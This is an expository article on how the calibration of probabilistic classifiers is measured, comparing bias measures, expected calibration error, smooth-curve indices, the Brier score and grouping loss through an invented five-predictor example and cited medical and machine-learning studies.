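# Measuring the calibration of probabilistic classifiers: squared-error measures, bias measures and the Brier score

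## Predicted probabilities and what it means for them to be calibrated

A probabilistic classifier is a model that takes the features of a case and returns the probability, between 0 and 1, that some event happens. For example, it may estimate the probability that it will rain on a given day, or that a patient will have a heart attack within ten years. Calibration is the agreement between these probabilities and how often the event happens. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician Philip Dawid defined a forecaster as well calibrated if, for example, 30 percent of the events they assign a probability of 30 percent occur in the long run.

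Few classifiers are perfectly calibrated, so it is useful to measure how far a given one falls short. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, counted 82 major metrics. Many of them belong to one of two families. Bias measures average the signed or absolute gaps between prediction and frequency, while squared-error measures average the squared gaps and usually take the square root of the result. People also use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, though it also reflects things other than calibration.

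Calibration is simplest with two outcomes, event or no event, where each case needs only one predicted probability because the two probabilities sum to one. With three or more classes, calibration has several definitions, and *Hierarchies of Calibration* (2026) describes a "perplexing variety of names" for them. For instance, "top-label calibration" has referred to two different conditions.

### Three things to compare a prediction with

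Let *f* be the prediction and *y* the outcome, where *y* = 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A test set is a list of such pairs. Comparing *f* with *y* in a single case reveals very little. A prediction of 0.7 is off by 0.3 when the event happens and by 0.7 when it doesn't, and as Lane points out, only a prediction of 0 or 1 can match a single outcome exactly. But if ten cases each have a prediction of 0.7 and the event happens in seven of them, the prediction exactly matches the fraction of cases in which the event happened.

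For a predicted probability *f*, the observed frequency *c(f)* is the share of cases receiving that prediction in which the event happens, across the whole population and not just the test set. The calibration gap is *f* minus *c(f)*, which is positive where the classifier's predictions are too high. A classifier is calibrated if the gap is zero for every probability it predicts.

A third candidate is the true probability *q*, the probability of the event given all the case's features. It often differs from the observed frequency *c(f)*, which is the average of *q* over all the cases that share a prediction. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, imagine a calibrated cancer-risk classifier that gives a group of people a probability of 0.6. Sixty percent of the group have cancer, but the group could consist of two equal-sized subgroups, one in which everybody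 has cancer and another in which 20 percent do. The classifier would then be calibrated even though its probability is wrong for every person in the group. *Beyond calibration* also identifies published work in which calibrated scores are confused with true probabilities, sometimes in the plain-English definition of calibration.

"True" also needs a qualification, because *q* depends on which features are recorded. Adding a blood test to the patient's file changes *q* even though the patient is the same. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) makes this explicit by introducing a further probability, the chance of the event given the full state of the world, which can differ between two people with identical features.

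The three targets differ greatly in how easy they are to get hold of. Outcomes are in the test set. Observed frequencies are not, but anyone with enough data can estimate them. True probabilities are out of reach in general, as Perez-Lebel and colleagues note, apart from special settings such as data with several labels per case. Yousef, Traoré and Briguglio (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, describe a similar trade-off between "what we need", the distance from a prediction to the underlying probability, and "what we have", the distance to the label. They can compute the distance to the probability only in simulations. (Their underlying probability is conditional on the classifier's score, so it equals *q* only if the score does not lump together cases with different true probabilities.)

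In medical statistics, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, define four increasingly strict levels of calibration: mean, weak, moderate and strong. Calibration in the sense used here, *f* = *c(f)*, is their moderate level. Strong calibration requires the prediction to be right for every possible combination of features, which amounts to *f* = *q*, a goal they call "utopic".

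### A population with two kinds of case

A small invented population makes these distinctions concrete. Half of the cases have a true probability of 0.2 and half have a true probability of 0.8, so the event happens in 50 percent of cases overall. That overall share is the base rate. Five predictors each assign one number to the low half and one to the high half:

| Predictor | Prediction for the low half (*q* = 0.2) | Prediction for the high half (*q* = 0.8) |
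|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Constant | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shifted | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Stretched | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| One-sided | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The constant predictor gives every case a probability of 0.5. For a case in the low half in which the event did not happen, that prediction differs from the outcome by 0.5 and from the true probability of 0.2 by 0.3. It equals the observed frequency, because the event happens in half of all cases.

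The shifted predictor gives the same case 0.3. Only low-half cases receive that value, so the observed frequency there is 0.2, the same as the true probability, and comparing the prediction with either one gives a difference of 0.1. *c(f)* and *q* are equal for every predictor in the table that keeps the two halves apart. They differ only for the constant predictor, which merges the halves.

### Reliability diagrams and binning

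The reliability diagram is the usual way to look at calibration. It plots the prediction on the horizontal axis and the frequency of the event on the vertical axis. If the predictions are perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. The weather forecasters' guide *Forecast verification* explains that points below the diagonal mean the probabilities are too high, and points above it mean they are too low.

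The exact predictor's diagram has two points, at 0.2 and 0.8, both on the diagonal. The constant predictor's diagram has a single point at the centre of the plot, also on the diagonal. The shifted predictor's diagram has one point at prediction 0.3 and frequency 0.2 and another at prediction 0.9 and frequency 0.8, both 0.1 below the diagonal.

The stretched predictor has one point above the diagonal, where the prediction is 0.1 and the frequency is 0.2, and one below it, where the prediction is 0.9 and the frequency is 0.8. The line through them is flatter than the diagonal and crosses it at 0.5. Overfitted models tend to produce this pattern. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues describe how a model too complex for its data gives risks that are too extreme, too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk patients. The one-sided predictor has one point on the diagonal, at 0.2, and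 another that lies 0.2 below the diagonal, at 1.0. Its prediction is 1.0 for half the population, but the event does not occur for a fifth of that half.

These diagrams are easy to draw because each predictor uses only one or two values. Real classifiers often give nearly every case a different probability, so too few cases share a prediction to estimate how often the event occurs at that value. The standard remedy is binning. The analyst divides the scale from 0 to 1 into intervals (ten of equal width, say), computes the frequency of the event among the cases whose predictions fall in each interval, and plots one point per interval.

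The horizontal position of each point affects how well calibrated a predictor looks. Some authors plot the point at the middle of the bin, but Lane recommends the average prediction inside it. For example, with two bins split at 0.5, all of the exact predictor's 0.2 predictions fall in the lower bin, whose midpoint is 0.25. Plotting the point at 0.25 makes these predictions appear 0.05 too high, even though the predictor is perfectly calibrated.

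A reliability diagram can depend heavily on the number of bins. In *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021) plotted the same 92 days of rain forecasts and outcomes for Niamey, Niger, using 9, 10 and 11 bins of equal width. The three diagrams differ drastically. Using bins with equal numbers of cases doesn't fully solve the problem, because identical forecast values can cluster at a bin boundary. The paper proposes fitting the observed frequencies with a curve that never decreases as the prediction rises, which determines the bins automatically.

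Wide bins have a different problem, which is that errors in opposite directions can cancel out. If all of the stretched predictor's cases go into one bin, the average prediction and the frequency of the event are both 0.5. The single point lies on the diagonal even though every case has an error of 0.1. Narrow bins avoid this, but each one holds fewer cases, so the frequencies are noisier.

### Telling cases apart

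The constant predictor is calibrated but useless for telling cases apart. Dimitriadis and colleagues note that a constant forecast equal to the base rate always satisfies the calibration condition. In a town where it rains on 30 percent of days, for example, a forecaster who announces a 30 percent chance every morning is calibrated, but nobody can use the forecast to decide which day to carry an umbrella. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado use a more extreme version of the example here, with true probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 and a constant prediction of 0.5.

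The constant predictor lacks discrimination, the tendency to give higher probabilities to cases in which the event happens than to cases in which it doesn't. The common measure of discrimination is the AUC, or "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of events correctly flagged against the share of non-events wrongly flagged as the decision threshold moves. The AUC is also the chance that a randomly chosen event case gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-event case, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means no discrimination and 1 means perfect separation.

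The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) give the example of an ovarian cancer model with an AUC of 0.91. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would make even a woman at extremely high risk appear safe, but the AUC would still be 0.91. In the invented population, the exact, shifted, stretched and one-sided predictors all rank the high half above the low half, so they have the same AUC. The constant predictor produces only ties, so its AUC is 0.5.

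Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues compare two models of ten-year heart risk that other researchers had tested on 2 million patients in the United Kingdom. QRISK2-2011 was well calibrated and had an AUC of 0.771. NICE Framingham had a slightly better AUC, 0.776, but overestimated the risk. At the traditional threshold of 20 percent, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham would select 206. Anyone choosing between them by AUC would pick NICE Framingham, which selects almost twice as many men, many of whom have a lower risk than it predicts.

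A perfectly calibrated classifier can have any AUC from 0.5 to 1. Medical researchers had earlier argued that calibration and discrimination compete, offering a supposed proof that any perfectly calibrated model has an AUC of 0.83. *Calibration of medical diagnostic classifier scores to the probability of disease* (Chen, Sahiner and colleagues, 2016) traces this number to an assumption that the predictions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which need not be true. In the paper's counterexample, the scores of diseased and healthy patients follow two bell curves of equal width. By its formula, the AUC is about 0.76 when the curves are one standard deviation apart and about 0.92 when they are two apart. In either case, an increasing function can turn the scores into perfectly calibrated probabilities without changing their order, which leaves the AUC the same.

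A classifier's strength, or signal strength, is how well its scores separate events from non-events. The name is slightly misleading because strength does not depend on the model alone. *Model-Based ROC Curve* stresses that measured discrimination also depends on the case mix, meaning the kinds of cases in the sample. In an extreme example, if the exact predictor is tested only on the low half, every case receives 0.2 and the AUC falls to 0.5, although every prediction is still correct.

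Recalibration replaces each prediction *f* with the observed frequency *c(f)*. It turns the shifted, stretched and one-sided predictors back into the exact one, but it leaves the constant predictor at 0.5 because that predictor's predictions contain no information about which half a case came from.

### Two meanings of "bias"

In forecasting, bias is a property of the predictions. A classifier has a positive mean bias if its average prediction exceeds the base rate. Its conditional bias at a given prediction is the gap between that prediction and the frequency of the outcome among the cases that receive it. The shifted predictor is biased in this sense because it predicts too high for everyone.

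Statisticians also use "bias" for a property of estimators. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, define the bias of a calibration measure as its average value over random test sets minus the true calibration error. A measure can therefore be biased even when the classifier is perfectly calibrated. They simulated such a classifier a million times with 200 cases each, sorted the cases into 15 bins, and computed the root of the average squared gap between the predictions and the estimated frequencies. The true calibration error was zero, but the measured values were systematically well above it. *V-ECE* (2026) explains that noise in the estimated frequencies inflates their distance from the predictions.

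Suppose we draw ten cases from the low half, where the exact predictor always predicts 0.2. The expected number of events is two, but exactly two occur in only about 30 percent of such draws. The other draws show an apparent gap, which may be positive or negative. The signed gaps cancel over many draws, but their absolute values and squares are never negative, so the average of either is above zero. Estimator bias can also be downward, as with the stretched predictor in its single bin, where the measured gap would be zero even with unlimited data.

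An estimator can be unbiased even when the classifier it measures is biased. For example, the average of *f* minus *y* over a random test set is an unbiased estimator of the classifier's bias. For the shifted predictor, this average will be too large in some test sets and too small in others, but its expected value is the amount by which the predictor is too high.

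## Bias measures: average signed and absolute gaps

The simplest check on a classifier compares the number of events it predicts with the number that occur. If its probabilities for 1,000 patients add up to 120, it predicts 120 events. Finer bias measures make the same comparison within narrow ranges of predicted probability.

### Mean bias and the observed-to-expected ratio

Mean bias is the average of *f* minus *y* over all *N* cases:

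mean bias = (1/*N*) Σ (*fᵢ* − *yᵢ*)

The average signed gap equals the average prediction minus the share of cases in which the event happened. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, gives this formula under the name calibration in the large. A value of 0.1 means that the predictions are ten percentage points too high on average. Kohn (2020), in *Mean Bias, Mean Absolute Error, and Brier Score*, gives its range as minus the base rate, when every prediction is 0, to one minus the base rate, when every prediction is 1.

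The observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio divides the number of events by the sum of the predictions. A ratio above 1 means the predictions are too low, which corresponds to a negative mean bias. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues computed the ratio for ADNEX, the ovarian cancer model with an AUC of 0.91, on 894 women, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour. It was 1.23, meaning there were 23 percent more cancers than the model predicted. This implies about 353 predicted cancers and a mean bias of about −0.09.

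The ratio is more revealing when events are rare. A mean bias of 0.01 gives a ratio of 0.98 at a base rate of 0.5, an error hardly worth correcting. At a base rate of 0.01, the same mean bias gives a ratio of 0.5, so the model predicts twice as many events as occur.

In the invented population, the shifted and one-sided predictors both have an average prediction of 0.6 against a base rate of 0.5, so their mean bias is 0.1 and their ratio is 0.83. The other three have an average prediction of 0.5, so their mean bias is 0 and their ratio is 1. The zero is misleading for the stretched predictor, whose errors in the two halves cancel. In Kohn's more extreme example, a model overestimates risk by 40 percentage points in a third of the population and underestimates it by 20 points in the rest, and its mean bias is also 0.

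### The calibration intercept and slope

In 1958 the statistician David Cox described a way of checking the spread of the predictions as well as their average. It uses the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(*f*/(1 − *f*)). The logit of 0.5 is 0, and the logits of 0.1 and 0.9 are −2.20 and 2.20. The analyst fits a logistic regression of the outcomes on the logits of the predictions:

logit of the event's probability = *a* + *b* × logit(*f*)

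The calibration slope is *b*, and its ideal value is 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are too moderate. The calibration intercept is the value of *a* when the analyst fixes *b* at 1, and its ideal value is 0. Fitting *a* this way makes the average adjusted prediction equal the observed share of events, so the intercept is zero exactly when mean bias is zero. Its sign is opposite to that of mean bias, so a negative intercept means the predictions are too high on average.

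The stretched predictor's predictions have logits of −2.20 and 2.20, while the observed frequencies of 0.2 and 0.8 have logits of −1.39 and 1.39. The slope is therefore 1.39 divided by 2.20, or 0.63, which detects the error that mean bias does not. The shifted predictor has an intercept of −0.67, so the correction roughly halves the odds in every prediction. Its slope is 0.91 rather than 1, even though both predictions are too high by 0.1, because moving from 0.8 to 0.9 changes the logit more than moving from 0.2 to 0.3.

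The regression cannot be fitted for the other two miscast cases. The constant predictor gives everyone the same logit, so the slope cannot be estimated. The one-sided predictor gives half the population a probability of 1, whose logit is infinite. Real models can produce infinite logits too. Austin and Steyerberg (2019), in *The Integrated Calibration Index (ICI) and related metrics*, could not use logits for a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, because some of its predictions were exactly 0.

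Some studies take both numbers from one regression in which *b* is free. *Using tree-based ensemble methods to produce a population-based mortality risk score* (2026) describes doing this for a model of deaths in Ontario. The resulting *a* is the fitted log odds for cases with a prediction of 0.5, not a measure of average error. For the shifted predictor, this *a* is −0.61 instead of −0.67, but the two values can differ much more when the slope is far from 1 and most predictions are far from 0.5.

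Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues describe a model of obstructive coronary artery disease developed on 5,677 patients at 18 European and American centres and tested by other researchers on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. The calibration intercept was −1.04, so the predicted risks were too high overall, and the slope was 0.63, so they were too extreme.

### Four levels of calibration

Each of these measures tests a different requirement. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues, in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined* (2016), introduced the four levels of calibration, which pair with the measures as follows:

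| Level | Requirement | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | The average prediction equals the base rate | Mean bias, O:E ratio or calibration intercept |
| Weak | The intercept is 0 and the slope is 1 | Calibration intercept and slope together |
| Moderate | *f* = *c(f)* for every prediction | Reliability diagram, or a summary of its gaps |
| Strong | The prediction is right for every combination of features | Observed frequency for each combination, where there are enough cases |

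The shifted and one-sided predictors fail the first level. The stretched predictor passes the first level but fails the second. The constant predictor is moderately calibrated, and only the exact predictor is strongly calibrated.

None of the five is weakly but not moderately calibrated, because that takes at least three different predictions. Suppose a model gives three equal-sized groups probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the event happens at rates of 0.25, 0.4 and 0.85. The intercept is exactly 0 and the slope 1, yet every prediction is wrong, by 0.05 in the outer groups and by 0.1 in the middle one. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues produced the same result by simulating 10,000 patients and fitting logistic regressions that left out a curved effect or an interaction between two features. The intercept and slope were perfect, but a flexible calibration curve departed from the diagonal.

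The calibration intercept and slope were bound to be perfect because they were computed on the same data used to fit the models. Standard logistic regression always gives an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 on its own training data. These values are therefore informative only when computed on new data, or with a method that imitates new data, such as cross-validation.

Strong calibration can rarely be tested. In another simulation in the same paper, four features with three values each gave 81 combinations. With 100 test patients, many combinations contained only one patient, so the observed frequency was 0 or 1. Even with 10,000 patients for fitting and 10,000 for testing, the frequencies were still off the diagonal. They matched the predictions almost perfectly only with 10 million patients for each.

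Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues prove that using a moderately calibrated model to decide whom to treat is at least as good as treating everyone or treating no one. Suppose a treatment is worthwhile for anyone whose risk is above 20 percent, and doctors treat the patients whose predictions exceed that. With moderate calibration, each group of patients with the same prediction has the event as often as predicted, so treating the groups above 20 percent is worthwhile on average and treating the rest is not. Weak calibration does not guarantee that using the model is at least as good as treating everyone or no one.

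### Signed gaps by bin and the expected calibration error

To test moderate calibration, the analyst needs the gap at each prediction, or in practice in each bin. The signed gap in a bin is the average prediction minus the share of cases in which the event happened. If bin *b* holds *n_b* of the *N* cases, then

mean bias = Σ (*n_b*/*N*) × gap*_b*

expected calibration error (ECE) = Σ (*n_b*/*N*) × |gap*_b*|

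The average absolute gap differs from the average signed gap only in taking the absolute value of each bin's gap before adding, so a positive gap in one bin can't cancel a negative gap in another. Errors can still cancel within a bin, and small test sets inflate the average absolute gap.

ECE can never be smaller than the size of the mean bias, and the two are equal when no two bins have gaps of opposite sign. The difference between them therefore shows how much the positive and negative gaps cancel in the mean bias. For ADNEX, the ECE was 0.091 and the mean bias works out to about −0.09, so almost all the gaps must have had the same sign. This is consistent with the reliability diagram, where the curve is almost entirely above the diagonal.

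With each prediction in its own bin and unlimited data, the measures for the invented population are:

| Predictor | Mean bias | O:E ratio | Intercept | Slope | ECE | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | undefined | 0 | 0 |
| Shifted | 0.1 | 0.83 | −0.67 | 0.91 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Stretched | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| One-sided | 0.1 | 0.83 | undefined | undefined | 0.1 | 0.2 |

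ECE detects the stretched predictor's miscalibration, but it gives the last three predictors the same value although each needs a different correction. The shifted predictor should come down by 0.1 everywhere, the stretched predictor should move towards 0.5 at both ends, and the one-sided predictor should change only in the high half.

Real models with similar ECEs can be miscalibrated in opposite directions. *A hierarchical machine learning model for predicting self-harm and suicidal behaviour* (2026) compares several models for hospital patients with schizophrenia. A logistic regression had an ECE of 0.099 and a calibration slope of 0.65, which means its predictions were too extreme. A two-stage model had an ECE of 0.118, with a widely overlapping confidence interval, but its slope of 2.69 means its predictions were far too moderate.

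Machine learning papers often compute ECE by comparing the model's confidence, which is the probability it gives to the class it considers most likely, with the share of those classifications that are correct. Lane describes this as the most common form of calibration for problems with several classes. With two classes, it changes what the sign of the gap means. When the shifted predictor gives a probability of 0.3, it classifies the case as a non-event with confidence 0.7, and it is right 80 percent of the time. Its confidence is 0.1 too low in that half of the cases and 0.1 too high in the other, so its average signed gap is 0. The stretched predictor has a confidence of 0.9 in both halves and is right 80 percent of the time, so its average signed gap is 0.1. The two predictors have swapped average signed gaps, so "overconfident" does not mean the same thing as "predicts too high".

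### Smooth curves and the largest gap

The integrated calibration index (ICI) replaces the bins with a smooth curve. Austin and Steyerberg fit the curve to the outcomes with loess, a method that runs a small regression around each point. They then average the distance between each prediction and the curve's height at that prediction, written *ĉ*(*f*):

ICI = (1/*N*) Σ |*fᵢ* − *ĉ*(*fᵢ*)|

An ICI of 0.02 means that predictions differ from the estimated frequencies by two percentage points on average. ICI depends on the smoothing method, much as ECE depends on the bins. For ADNEX, ICI and ECE were almost the same, 0.094 and 0.091. The Ontario mortality study used 100 bins because the smooth curve was too slow to compute, so its version of ICI is an ECE.

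An average gap can be small even when the error is large for a few people. The biostatistician Frank Harrell proposed Emax, the largest distance between the curve and the diagonal. Austin and Steyerberg later added E50 and E90, the median and 90th percentile of the distances across all cases.

The average and the maximum can rank models in opposite orders. Austin and Steyerberg trained four models on 9,298 heart attack patients to predict death within 30 days, and tested them on 6,932 later patients. Two of them came out as follows:

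| Model | ICI | E90 | Emax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with curved effects | 0.013 | 0.024 | 0.227 |
| Random forest | 0.027 | 0.063 | 0.066 |

Of the four models, the logistic regression had the lowest average gap and the random forest the highest, but the random forest had the smallest maximum gap. The logistic regression was off by at most 0.024 for nine in ten patients. Its maximum gap of 0.227 came from patients with predictions above 0.10.

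The estimate of that gap is also unreliable. Its 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.076 to 0.437, and switching to another smoothing routine reduced the estimate to 0.148, while the same switch changed the ICI only from 0.013 to 0.012. The differences between the models' largest gaps were all compatible with zero. The average gap is the better basis for choosing a model here, though someone who mainly treats high-risk patients might reasonably compute it for those patients alone. Austin and Steyerberg also argue that no single ICI value marks acceptable calibration, because how much an error matters depends on the setting.

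The maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap across bins, and it has two definitions. *Calibrated bagging deep learning for image semantic segmentation* uses the usual one, the largest absolute gap in any bin, which is never smaller than ECE. *Comparing Calibration Error Metrics*, a University of Washington teaching note, weights each gap by the bin's share of cases before taking the maximum, so the result is never larger than ECE. The one-sided predictor has an MCE of 0.2 by the first definition and 0.1 by the second.

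### Mean absolute error is not a calibration measure

Kohn lists mean absolute error, the average of |*f* − *y*|, among the quantities people use to assess calibration. It looks like ECE, but it compares each prediction with a single outcome rather than a frequency, so a model can improve its score by rounding its predictions to 0 or 1. To prove this, let *p* be the probability of the event in a group of cases and *r* the prediction they all receive.

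1. The expected absolute error is *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*r* = *p* + (1 − 2*p*)*r*.
2. This is a straight line in *r*, so it is lowest at *r* = 0 if *p* is below one half, and at *r* = 1 if *p* is above one half.

In the invented population, the exact predictor has a mean absolute error of 0.32. The stretched predictor does better, with 0.26, and a predictor that gives 0 to the low half and 1 to the high half does best, with 0.20. Their ECEs are 0, 0.1 and 0.2, so the two measures rank the predictors in opposite orders.

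Van Calster, Collins and colleagues demonstrated the problem in 2,000 simulated datasets of 1,000 people each. One of their deliberately wrong models divided every true probability below 0.5 by ten and moved the rest correspondingly closer to 1. Its mean absolute error averaged 0.282, lower than the 0.354 for the true probabilities, but its ECE was much worse, at 0.185 compared with 0.033.

Statisticians call a measure proper if, on average, no predictions can score better than the true probabilities. Mean absolute error is therefore improper. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues list ECE as strictly proper, meaning that only the true probabilities achieve the best score, while *Achieving well-informed decision-making in drug discovery* (2025) calls calibration errors improper because they measure calibration alone. Neither label seems right for ECE with unlimited data, because nothing can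 beat the true probabilities, which score 0, but the constant predictor also scores 0. "Semi-proper", which Van Calster, Collins and colleagues use for measures that allow such ties, fits better. The tie did not appear in their simulation because none of the ten wrong models was a constant.

### The case for and against signed measures

The main advantage of signed measures is that they show what to correct. In the same simulation, one model added 0.75 to the logit of every true probability and another subtracted 1. Their ECEs were nearly identical (0.145 and 0.148), but their calibration intercepts were −0.75 and 1.00, the amounts to add to the logits to undo the errors. A third model doubled every logit, and its calibration slope was 0.50, the factor that reverses the doubling.

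Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues connect these numbers to the usual ways of updating a model. Adding the intercept to every logit corrects mean calibration. Fitting *a* and *b* together and applying both corrects weak calibration. Further correction usually requires re-estimating the effects of individual features. Signed summaries also need less data than a flexible curve. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues recommend at least 100 events and 100 non-events for the intercept and slope, and at least 200 of each for a flexible curve.

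A poorly calibrated classifier can still score well on these measures. Its mean bias can be zero because large errors cancel, and the three-group example shows that its slope can be perfect as well. The intercept and slope also describe errors on the logit scale, which few readers find intuitive, and they assume that a straight line on that scale describes the miscalibration.

Reporting mean bias and ECE together helps, because a mean bias near zero with a large ECE means errors in opposite directions are cancelling. But the shifted and one-sided predictors have the same mean bias and the same ECE. They differ in their signed gaps per bin, which are 0.1 and 0.1 for the shifted predictor and 0 and 0.2 for the one-sided one. This is why Van Calster, Collins and colleagues treat all single-number calibration measures as optional and recommend always showing the reliability diagram.

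## Squared-error measures: three quantities called root-mean-square error

Squaring the gaps is another way to stop positive and negative ones from cancelling. A root-mean-square (RMS) error squares each difference, averages the squares and takes the square root, which puts the result back on the probability scale. Its meaning depends on what one subtracts from the prediction, and there are three candidates:

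RMS calibration error = √ average of (*f* − *c(f)*)²

RMSE to the true probability = √ average of (*f* − *q*)²

root Brier score = √ average of (*f* − *y*)²

In the invented population, with unlimited data and each prediction in its own bin, they come out as follows:

| Predictor | ECE | RMS calibration error | RMSE to the true probability | Root Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.400 |
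| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.500 |
| Shifted | 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.412 |
| Stretched | 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.412 |
| One-sided | 0.1 | 0.141 | 0.141 | 0.424 |

The root Brier score is 0.4 even for the exact predictor, because a correct prediction of 0.2 differs from every outcome by 0.2 or 0.8. The shifted predictor's probabilities are wrong by 10 percentage points, so its root Brier score of 0.412 should not be read as an error of 41 percentage points.

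### What real data can supply

The root Brier score depends only on predictions and outcomes, so an analyst can compute it exactly for any test set. RMS calibration error depends on the observed frequencies, which the analyst has to estimate. In *AugMix*, Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) sort the test cases by confidence, divide them into bins of 100 and compute the measure from the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin.

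The result is only an approximation. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, point out that if a classifier's predictions vary continuously, nobody can estimate *c(f)* without assuming that it changes smoothly, which the data cannot confirm. They also prove that with unlimited data, binning can understate the RMS calibration error but never overstate it. With 15 bins, a recalibrated image classifier appeared to have an error of about 0.02, but finer bins showed that the error was at least twice that. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, note that no method can estimate ECE with guaranteed accuracy without assumptions either.

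RMSE to the true probability is mostly confined to simulations, where the researcher chose *q* and can look it up.

The names are confusing. Yousef and colleagues prefer square roots because they have the same units as a probability, and they abbreviate the root Brier score to "RB". RB is a squared-error measure and has no sign, but in a paper about calibration it could easily be mistaken for a kind of bias. Their "RMSE" compares the prediction with the probability of the event given the classifier's original score. If the recalibration method gives every score a different probability, as logistic regression does, this equals the RMS calibration error, because *c(f)* is then also the probability given the score.

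Yousef and colleagues use "mean squared error" for the squared distance to the underlying probability, but Kumar and colleagues use it for the Brier score. *Beyond calibration* uses "calibration loss" for the average of (*f* − *c(f)*)², while *Calibrating sufficiently* (2021) uses it for the average squared distance to the true probability. The only safe way to tell which quantity a paper reports is to check its formula.

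### Splitting the distance to the true probability

RMS calibration error and RMSE to the true probability differ only for the constant predictor, which gives one probability to cases with different risks. The difference has an exact formula:

1. Write *f* − *q* as (*f* − *c(f)*) + (*c(f)* − *q*).
2. Square it and average over all cases. This gives the average of (*f* − *c(f)*)², plus the average of (*c(f)* − *q*)², plus twice the average of the product (*f* − *c(f)*)(*c(f)* − *q*).
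3. Now look only at the cases that share one prediction. For them *f* − *c(f)* is a fixed number, and *c(f)* − *q* averages to zero because *c(f)* is the average of their true probabilities. The product therefore averages to zero in every such group, and so it does overall.

This leaves

average of (*f* − *q*)² = (RMS calibration error)² + average of (*c(f)* − *q*)²

The last term is the grouping loss. It is the average variance of the true probabilities among cases with the same prediction.

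Suppose a predictor gives everyone in the invented population 0.6. The observed frequency is 0.5, so the squared calibration gap is 0.01. The true probabilities are each 0.3 away from 0.5, so the grouping loss is 0.09, and the two terms sum to 0.10. Direct calculation gives the same total. The predictions miss the true probabilities by 0.4 in the low half and by 0.2 in the high half, and the average of 0.16 and 0.04 is 0.10. The cross term, before doubling, is +0.03 in the low half and −0.03 in the high half, so it averages to zero.

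Absolute values don't split this way. The average absolute distance to the true probability is 0.3 for constant predictions of both 0.6 and 0.5, even though only the prediction of 0.5 is calibrated.

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado prove a version of the split for every proper score, including the logarithmic one, using a different measure of distance in place of the squared difference. They also extend the split to the chance of the event given the full state of the world. The distance from the prediction to that chance has a third term, the variance of the chance around *q*. Only recording more features can reduce this term.

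The grouping loss is zero exactly when all cases with the same prediction have the same true probability. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) notes that this happens, for example, when the classifier gives every distinct set of features its own prediction. But a tiny change in the predictions can be enough to bring the grouping loss to zero. Suppose the constant predictor changes to 0.499 for the low half and 0.501 for the high half. The RMSE to the true probability is still about 0.3, but because the two halves no longer share a prediction, the grouping loss drops from 0.09 to 0 and the RMS calibration error rises from 0 to 0.299.

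In practice both predictions would fall in the same bin, and the analyst would again see no calibration gap. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that binning always errs in this direction, by adding any variation in *c(f)* within a bin to the grouping loss. For any set of bins, Kumar and colleagues construct an extreme case, a population whose binned RMS calibration error is 0 but whose true RMS calibration error is at least 0.49.

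### Estimating the grouping loss

The grouping loss depends on the true probabilities *q*, which are unknown, but Perez-Lebel and colleagues found a way to estimate part of it. They use a decision tree to divide the cases in a bin into regions with different features. They choose the regions using half the data and measure how often the event happens in each region using the other half. If a bin with an observed frequency of 0.7 splits into two equal regions with frequencies of 0.6 and 0.8, the true probabilities in that bin have a variance of at least 0.01. They then subtract the variation caused by sampling noise and by binning. In their simulations, the uncorrected estimate was far too high, while the corrected one came close to the true value if there were enough regions.

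The estimate is a lower bound because risks can also vary inside a region. A high value shows that a classifier groups together cases it should separate, but a low value may only mean that the tree's regions are poor.

They applied the method to 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They found little or no grouping loss on the standard validation images, but most of the classifiers had a substantial amount on a set of paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of the same objects. After recalibration, one of them, ConvNeXt, was calibrated on these renditions but strongly overconfident in one part of the feature space and underconfident in another. A text classifier also had grouping loss on five topics absent from its training, with no evidence of any on the five it had trained on. Recalibration did not help in either experiment.

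Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, asked the language model Mistral-7B for people's birth dates and scored its confidence by how consistently it answered when asked again. Overall, the confidence was close to the share of correct answers. The match was satisfactory for Americans and French people but very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people. Yet the estimated grouping loss was only about a sixth of the squared calibration error, which was itself low. The groups with a poor match may have been a small part of the sample, or the tree may not have isolated them. A small estimated grouping loss is therefore only weak evidence that confidence matches accuracy for any particular group.

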